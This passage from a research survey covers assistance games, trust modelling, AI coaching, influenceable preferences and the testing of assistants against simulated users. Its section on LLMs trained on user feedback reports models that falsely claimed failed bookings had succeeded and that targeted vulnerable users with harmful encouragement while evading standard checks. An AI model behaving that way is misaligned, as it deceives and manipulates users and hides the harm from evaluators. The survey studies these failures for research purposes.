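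In all of this work, the agent that treats its partner as part of the environment is the easiest to steer. An assistant that keeps learning but models the person's policy as fixed can be steered in the same way. This matters little if the person shares the assistant's goals, but a shop's selling agent could train a buyer's assistant to accept worse deals.

### Trust as a hidden state

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) models trust as a hidden state that a robot's actions can change. In its simulated task, a robot collects objects from shelves while a person watches. The robot can ask her for help, and she can interrupt if she expects it to fail. The team scores 3 if the robot succeeds, 1 if it asks for help, 0 if she interrupts, and −4 if it fails. The robot succeeds 75% of the time with objects that are hard to reach.

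Mangalindan and colleagues used the behaviour of 33 people to estimate how trust in a robot moves between a high and a low level. With hard objects, people let the robot try 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. If the robot succeeded with a hard object, low trust became high with probability 0.64. If it asked for help instead, the probability was 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17, so asking may not raise trust at all.

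The resulting policy asked for help with hard objects unless the probability of high trust was above about 0.73. The comparison policy ignored trust and never asked, because trying was worth 1.02 points on average and asking was worth 1. Eighteen new people worked with both policies. Their median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other, a statistically significant difference.

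This gain may come from estimating the person's trust rather than changing it. An attempt that she allows is worth $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$, so trying is better than asking when she is at least 80% likely to allow the attempt. According to the estimates, she reaches that likelihood when the probability of high trust is about 0.73, which is the same threshold. A robot that tracked her trust but optimized only for the current object would therefore follow nearly the same rule.

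High trust is useful here because the robot is reliable. If it succeeded with only half of the hard objects, the team would lose 0.5 on average each time she let it try, and a good assistant would aim to lower her trust.

### Coaching instead of doing

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built an assistant whose purpose is to improve the person's skill. A learner flies a simulated racing drone through a series of gates, and the coach blends her command with an expert program's command, $a^*$:

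$$a = \lambda a^* + (1 - \lambda) a^H.$$

A coach designed to produce fast laps now would keep $\lambda$ close to 1. Wang and colleagues instead want the coach to maximise the value of independence, meaning how well the learner would fly if the help stopped immediately. The learner's reward is her performance with help, so they treat coaching as a game with two different rewards. This makes it different from a standard assistance game.

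A separate reward isn't always necessary. In the dinner example, a shared reward favoured coaching once the assistant planned far enough ahead with the right $f$. The separate reward matters when the learner would rather have the easy lap, and the coach then puts its designer's judgement ahead of hers.

The coach trained with simulated learners whose skill changed at random after successes and failures. Wang and colleagues assumed that beginners learn most from success and that skilled pilots learn more from their mistakes. With real people, the coach estimates their skill at each gate from how quickly they pass through it, then gives less help where they need less.

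They randomly assigned 33 people to this coach, to one that withdrew help on a fixed schedule, or to a copilot that intervened as little as possible to keep the drone safe. Training took 15 laps, or about 40 minutes. The table compares test laps before and after training:

| Trained with | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive coach | −27.9% | −3.52 |
| Fixed schedule | −11.3% | −2.00 |
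| Copilot | −6.2% | −1.11 |

Only the group with the adaptive coach improved significantly on both measures. However, with 11 people per group, none of the differences between that group and the others was statistically significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16). Nobody practised without an AI, so ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement.

The copilot group provides a small randomised test of whether constant help erodes skill. Its members improved slightly on average, but by no more than chance could explain. Wang and colleagues cite earlier warnings of over-reliance, such as Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Forty minutes of flying is too short to show whether people lose skills over months of relying on an assistant, and without an unaided group, we can't tell whether the copilot slowed participants' learning.

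### A lever over the person

An assistant that plans with $f$ can account for the side effects of its help, but it can also exploit them. It can use predictions about what raises trust to gain trust it doesn't deserve. If $f$ predicts that people who lose a skill come back more often, and the assistant is rewarded for visits, it has an incentive to let the skill decay.

A planner that models a person as fixed never chooses an action in order to change her, because no action in its model can. Its actions can still make her dependent, but its calculations will not include that effect. Interactive POMDPs partly relax this assumption by allowing an agent to influence what another believes but not what it wants.

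The fixed model protects people only if the assistant chooses its actions using only that model. A system that learns by trial and error from real reactions can learn to change people without any model of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of recommender systems that learn to maximise long-term clicks. If changing a user's tastes leads to more clicks later, training rewards the change. They conclude that leaving influence out of the model does not solve the problem.

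### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard decision problem to let the person's preferences, $\theta$, change in response to the assistant's actions. The transition rule becomes $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, which is the earlier equation with $\theta$ as part of $x$. This makes the assistant's influence explicit, but a designer must still decide which $\theta$ to use to evaluate each action.

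Suppose an assistant can leave a person to practise the piano in the evening, as she would without it, or suggest short videos. Watching videos gives her new preferences from the next evening on, while an evening of practice restores the old ones:

| | Practice | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Value by her earlier preferences | 2 | 0 |
| Value by her later preferences | 1 | 4 |

Over three evenings, practice is worth 6 by her earlier preferences. Three evenings of videos are worth 0 by those preferences and 12 by her later ones. If each evening counts by the preferences she has at the time, videos are worth $0 + 4 + 4 = 8$. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which disagree about what the assistant should do:

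| Objective | Preferences that count | Choice | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those she has at each moment | videos | rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | those she has at the end | videos | ignores objections she held before the influence |
| Initial reward | those she had at the start | practice | can lock in preferences she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | those she would have had without the assistant | practice | gives up on helping her improve on that course |
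| Constrained real-time | those at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how they develop | practice | may rule out most useful help |
| Myopic reward | those she has now, for the current step only | practice | misses delayed harm and limits what the assistant can do |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designer selects | depends on the set | the designer must decide which preferences are right |
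| ParetoUD | all of them; none may rate the plan below doing nothing | practice | often allows nothing except inaction |

Whether the objectives that choose practice seem like the good ones depends on the story. If we replace practising the piano with spending the evening alone, and videos with going to a choir that she dislikes at first and then loves, the numbers can stay the same, but most people would want the assistant to suggest the choir. Carroll and colleagues use their own examples to make the same point, that the mathematics alone may not determine which influence is legitimate.

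Counting only a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Changing how far ahead the assistant plans has mixed effects. In the piano example, practice earns more real-time reward than videos over one evening, the same over two, and less over three or more, so a short horizon removes the incentive to choose videos. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a longer horizon discourages it. Under final reward, videos are the better choice even over a single evening, because they change the preferences used to evaluate them.

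### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Admitting the failure tends to earn a bad rating. The models learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

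In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while it still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this chatbot from the original. A human model based on the average user would not show the harm either, because the average user received good advice.

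Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. They also had another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to more subtly discouraging people from booking.

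The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon did not prevent manipulation. Most of these behaviours exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see, rather than changing their preferences. The closest case to influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense was the trained model making undecided users more likely to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in that setting was unrealistic. Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose the 2% figure, so it doesn't measure how many real people are susceptible.

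### Protecting the person's ability to act

One proposed remedy is to stop inferring preferences and instead help people have more control over what happens. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures this control by how much information the person's current action carries about a future state, $s^+$:

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right].$$

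The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity, called effective empowerment, over time. If a person is equally likely to choose either of two doors, and her choice determines where she ends up, her effective empowerment is one bit. If an obstacle blocks one door and she ends up in the same place whatever she does, it is zero. An assistant would therefore clear the obstacle without knowing where she wants to go. In simulations, the method outperformed earlier ones and also worked in Overcooked.

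The measure depends on what the person currently does, so it can give odd results. If she always takes the left door, her action carries no information, so the assistant gains nothing from keeping either door open for her. The score can also fall when she is able to undo a choice. If she often turns back, her first choice carries less information about where she ends up, although most people would say that being able to turn back gives her more control.

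The proof that empowerment puts a lower bound on people's reward requires strong assumptions. People must choose in a Boltzmann-rational way, their possible goals must be spread uniformly over all states, and the assistant must look far enough ahead. Real goals are much more concentrated. Someone who wants to keep her job may not benefit from an assistant that makes it easy to get many others. Empowerment also contains no term for a person's preferences, so an assistant that maximises it has no reason to protect them, though it has no direct reason to manipulate them.

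The assistant could also plan with a fixed human model, and the designer could then use an estimate of $f$ to predict how the plan would affect the person's trust, skill and preferences. This reveals side effects without letting the planner optimise for them. But if the designer rejects plans until one passes, the search will favour plans whose influence the estimate of $f$ fails to detect. The designer still has to decide which changes in the person are acceptable.

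## Testing assistants against simulated people

Recruiting people to test whether an assistant helps them is slow and expensive, so designers first test most assistants on a simulated person, often the same one used in training. If the simulated person's policy is fixed, the test cannot show what happens when people change their behaviour in response to the assistant.

Let $\hat\pi^H$ be the human model, $\pi^H_0$ the policy people followed when the designer recorded them, and $\pi^H_A$ the policy they follow with the new assistant, $\pi^A$. A simulated test measures $J(\hat\pi^H, \pi^A)$, but real users get $J(\pi^H_A, \pi^A)$. The difference is

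$$\underbrace{J(\pi^H_0,\pi^A) - J(\hat\pi^H,\pi^A)}_{\text{copying error}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(\pi^H_A,\pi^A) - J(\pi^H_0,\pi^A)}_{\text{adaptation}}.$$

More recordings of the same kind reduce the copying error but don't help measure adaptation, because everyone in them was working alone or with some other partner.

### A Minecraft assistant and eight simulated builders

The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues used to test AssistanceZero has vastly more possible goals than earlier assistance games, which had fewer than 20. The human and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. The human sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. If $d(s, \theta)$ is the number of placements and removals still needed to make the structure match the blueprint $\theta$, the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$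 is $d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$. A correct placement or removal earns 1, and a wrong one earns −1.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, barely learned to help. Most of its early guesses were wrong and cost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

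- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant;
- a value head, which estimates future reward;
- a goal head, which predicts the block that belongs at each location;
- a human-action head, which predicts the person's next move.

Before each move in training, the program searches through possible futures. It tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the human-action head, averages the reward over the goals it estimates are likely, and continues from the resulting state. The human-action head learns from games with the human model, so it predicts that model's actions, not those of people in general. If real users would respond to some action in a way the human model never does, the search leaves that response out.

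The assistant built 27% of the house when paired with a human model that imitated recorded players. Together they completed 79.8% of the house, compared with 70.8% for the human model alone. The human model placed or broke 158 blocks when it had the assistant's help, down from 200 when it worked alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight human models. Two learned to build efficiently through reinforcement learning, without human data. Three cloned the behaviour of five people, who had played nine games alone and nine with an experienced player as their assistant. The last three, called piKL models, started from the cloned policies and searched for actions that earned more reward while staying close to the clone's behaviour.

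| Human model | Error for people alone | Error for people with an assistant | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone of solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Clone of assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Clone of all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
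| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The error is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The two efficient builders build much faster than people and predict their actions very badly. The clones predict people best but build more slowly than people do, because the clones' small mistakes add up. The piKL models predict slightly less accurately than the clones but build at close to human speed.

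Next, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with the others. In most pairings, the simulated person needed fewer actions and finished at least as much of the house as it did alone. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the PPO and AlphaZero models the worst. This test can reveal whether an assistant has learned the quirks of one human model. But none of the eight models keeps learning after training, so the test covers different errors in copying people and omits most of what people might do differently with a new assistant.

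### What memory adds to the prediction

The clone of all games predicted people better when it had a memory, even though in theory the human policy in this game depends only on the current state and the goal. Without a memory, its error rose from 1.89 to 2.13 for people playing alone and from 1.99 to 2.12 for people with an assistant. When the researchers kept the memory but removed the person's previous action from the input, the errors rose to 2.40 and 2.36.

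By Kuhn's theorem, a group of people with different fixed habits can look just like one person with a memory, so people may not have changed their approach as they played. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory may help the model capture differences in skill.

The table contains a more direct hint that people adapt to an assistant. The clone of solo games had an error 0.09 higher than the clone of assisted games when predicting people with an assistant. When predicting people playing alone, the clone of assisted games had the higher error, by 0.02. People may have acted slightly differently when they had help, though an assistant also leads them into situations that solo players seldom reach. With nine games of each kind, the differences could easily be due to chance. The assistant in the recorded games was also a human expert, so the recordings can't show how people respond to AssistanceZero.

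### One house with each assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues also had 16 people test the assistant trained with the last piKL model. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the human helper, and with an expert human, in an order that varied between people. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break other wrong blocks itself.

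This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a fixed human model can help people it has just met. But each person built only one house with each assistant. People get faster at building a house they have built before, so the researchers balanced the order of the conditions to cancel out this effect. This makes the comparison fair, but it treats learning as an effect to remove. Someone who discovered that breaking one block makes the assistant fix a whole wall might start using broken blocks as signals, or check the assistant's work less carefully. The study was too short to show whether people would adapt in these ways. The participants also received no information about the assistants, so the study could not test whether expectations matter.

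### Partners that had only played with themselves

An earlier study of Overcooked, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), showed how much the choice of training partner matters. It began with a difference between competition and cooperation. An agent that expects a perfect opponent does even better when the opponent makes a mistake, but an agent that expects a perfect teammate may choose a plan that fails when the teammate does something else.

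"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" split recordings of pairs of people playing a cooking game into two halves. It cloned a human model from one half to train an agent, and a "proxy human" from the other half to test it. Agents trained by self-play, meaning only with copies of themselves, scored very well with those copies but far worse with the proxy human. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only one of the two pots, so they waited for soup from that pot while their partner filled the other. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and did much better with the proxy human.

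With 60 real people, the agent trained with the human model again did significantly better than the self-play agents, but the gap was smaller. Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap shrank because people can work out how to get the best from a strange partner. For example, self-play agents kept trying to walk through a particular corner even when someone was standing there. People could learn to keep out of the way, but the proxy human could not. If this guess is right, people's adaptation raised the self-play agents' scores, and the simulated test exaggerated how bad those agents were. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled people's policies as stationary, and they suggest retraining the human model on new data from people playing with the current agent.

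Later work revised the explanation for the self-play failures. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) still trained agents only with copies of themselves, but started their practice games from situations that arise when different agents meet. In the hardest kitchen, the average score with unfamiliar agents rose from 59 to 140, while the score with copies rose from 163 to 184. Much of the original failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. These partners were all programs, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure with people has the same cause.

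Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchens are a poor test of coordination with strangers. They designed new ones, including some where no fixed policy is enough and the players have to settle on a convention during the game. Existing methods did poorly in many of them.

Studies with people still tend to give them little time with each agent. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent. In Wang and colleagues' study of CooT, people played seven games in each kitchen, each with a different agent. Neither design gives a person and an agent time to adapt to each other.

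### Language models in the role of the user

The simulated person used to test a chatbot is usually another language model told to act as a user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and as many as 77.8% with a simulator. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators were more cooperative and volunteered more information at once. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15%. In a small trial, the researchers told one simulator how people behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

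Simulated users can understate an agent's success as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, set by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent's simulated success rate averaged 50% by design, close to its average of 45.2% with American participants. But it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

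Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. An agent that completes a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. That doesn't explain the differences between groups of people. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

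In medicine, the gap between simulated and real people was large enough to change the conclusion. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of symptoms and asked them what might be wrong. Simulated patients who consulted language models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Real people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. The simulated results also did not predict which cases people would find hard.

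Bean and colleagues read 30 of the real conversations and found that the first message left out important information in 16 of them. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But testing with a simulated patient who describes all their symptoms would not show that improvement.

The choice of simulator also affects what an assistant learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. The first two columns of scores are ratings by other language models, out of 100. The last gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained assistant to the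 original, from a study with 283 people:

| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on real messages | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (original) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Simulator trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant in the second row improved by 20 points when tested with the simulator it was trained with, but people liked it no better than the original. With the other simulator, its lead shrank and it fell well behind the third assistant, which was a warning sign. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator also has to stay realistic as the assistant changes during training. Real messages written to older chatbots can't guarantee that.

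### Does the simulator react as people do?

A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still react wrongly when the assistant behaves differently. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used real conversations in which a chatbot either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Among the users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

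The simulator reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back against 21% of challenges that another model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for people. It sometimes argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. Other simulators came closer to the human pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back 20 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, compared with 12 points for the people in those conversations, though it pushed back too often overall. The challenges and endorsements came from different conversations, so differences in topic may explain some of the human result.

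Standard checks on simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as accepting broken work. Three existing sets of tests caught only five or six of them, and their combined scores were higher for the users who accepted broken work. A new set of tests by the same researchers caught all ten.

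One of the planted faults is a small-scale version of the fixed-policy assumption. A real user complains because an agent did a bad job, but the simulator's profile describes her as a critical person. The simulated user then keeps complaining even when a new agent does good work.

Running several simulators is no substitute for testing with people either. As *Wrong Together* (2026) warns, simulators may agree because they share an error.

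### Tests that could expose each assumption

To find out whether people's policies depend on the assistant, a researcher can randomly assign them to assistants A and B and fit a human model to each group. Let $L(A \to B)$ be the prediction error of the model fitted to people using A when it predicts people using B. The cost of assuming that people behave the same way with both is

$$L(A \to B) - L(B \to B).$$

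In the earlier music example, the share of liked songs that listeners dismissed rose from 20% to 60% with the new assistant. A model fitted to the old service has an extra error of $0.6 \ln 3 + 0.4 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.38$ for each song that listeners like, and none for those they dislike. To measure this, the researcher would need to ask people separately which songs they like. She should also compare people in the same situations, since two assistants may lead them into different situations. She should then run a simulator through the same experiment to see whether it changes as much as people do.

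Repeated sessions test whether a policy stays the same. Some people could use one assistant every week for two months while others do the same tasks alone. If a human model fitted to the first week predicts the last week badly in both groups, people have changed with practice. If its predictions get worse mainly in the group with the assistant, the assistant is probably part of the cause. Removing the assistant for a final session would show whether people have lost skills, and replacing it with a different one would show which habits carry over.

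Researchers can also keep the assistant the same and vary what they tell people about it, as Cen and colleagues did with their music player. A similar experiment could test whether people hide their goals. The researcher would give each participant a private goal, pay them for achieving it, and tell half of them that a seller will see the assistant's guess about their goal and use it to set a price. If the actions of this half reveal less about their goals than the actions of the other half, they are hiding their goals. The payments need to be real, because a simulated user told to be secretive loses nothing if the seller learns its goal.

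A designer can test what happens when the true policy is missing from the prior by training the assistant with simulated people at some levels of reasoning and testing it with simulated people at others. In the block game with a prior of 0.1 for the wide shape, a designer who tested only with teachers would choose the pragmatic assistant. If she also tested with literal people, who are one level down, she would find that the pragmatic assistant does much worse with them than the literal assistant does.

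The designer should also record how confident the assistant is with the held-out players, since it may become sure of the wrong goal. This test needs no human participants, so it is the cheapest of the four. But it covers only the kinds of reasoning the designer has thought to simulate, and she would need recordings of real users to find out whether any of them reason that way.
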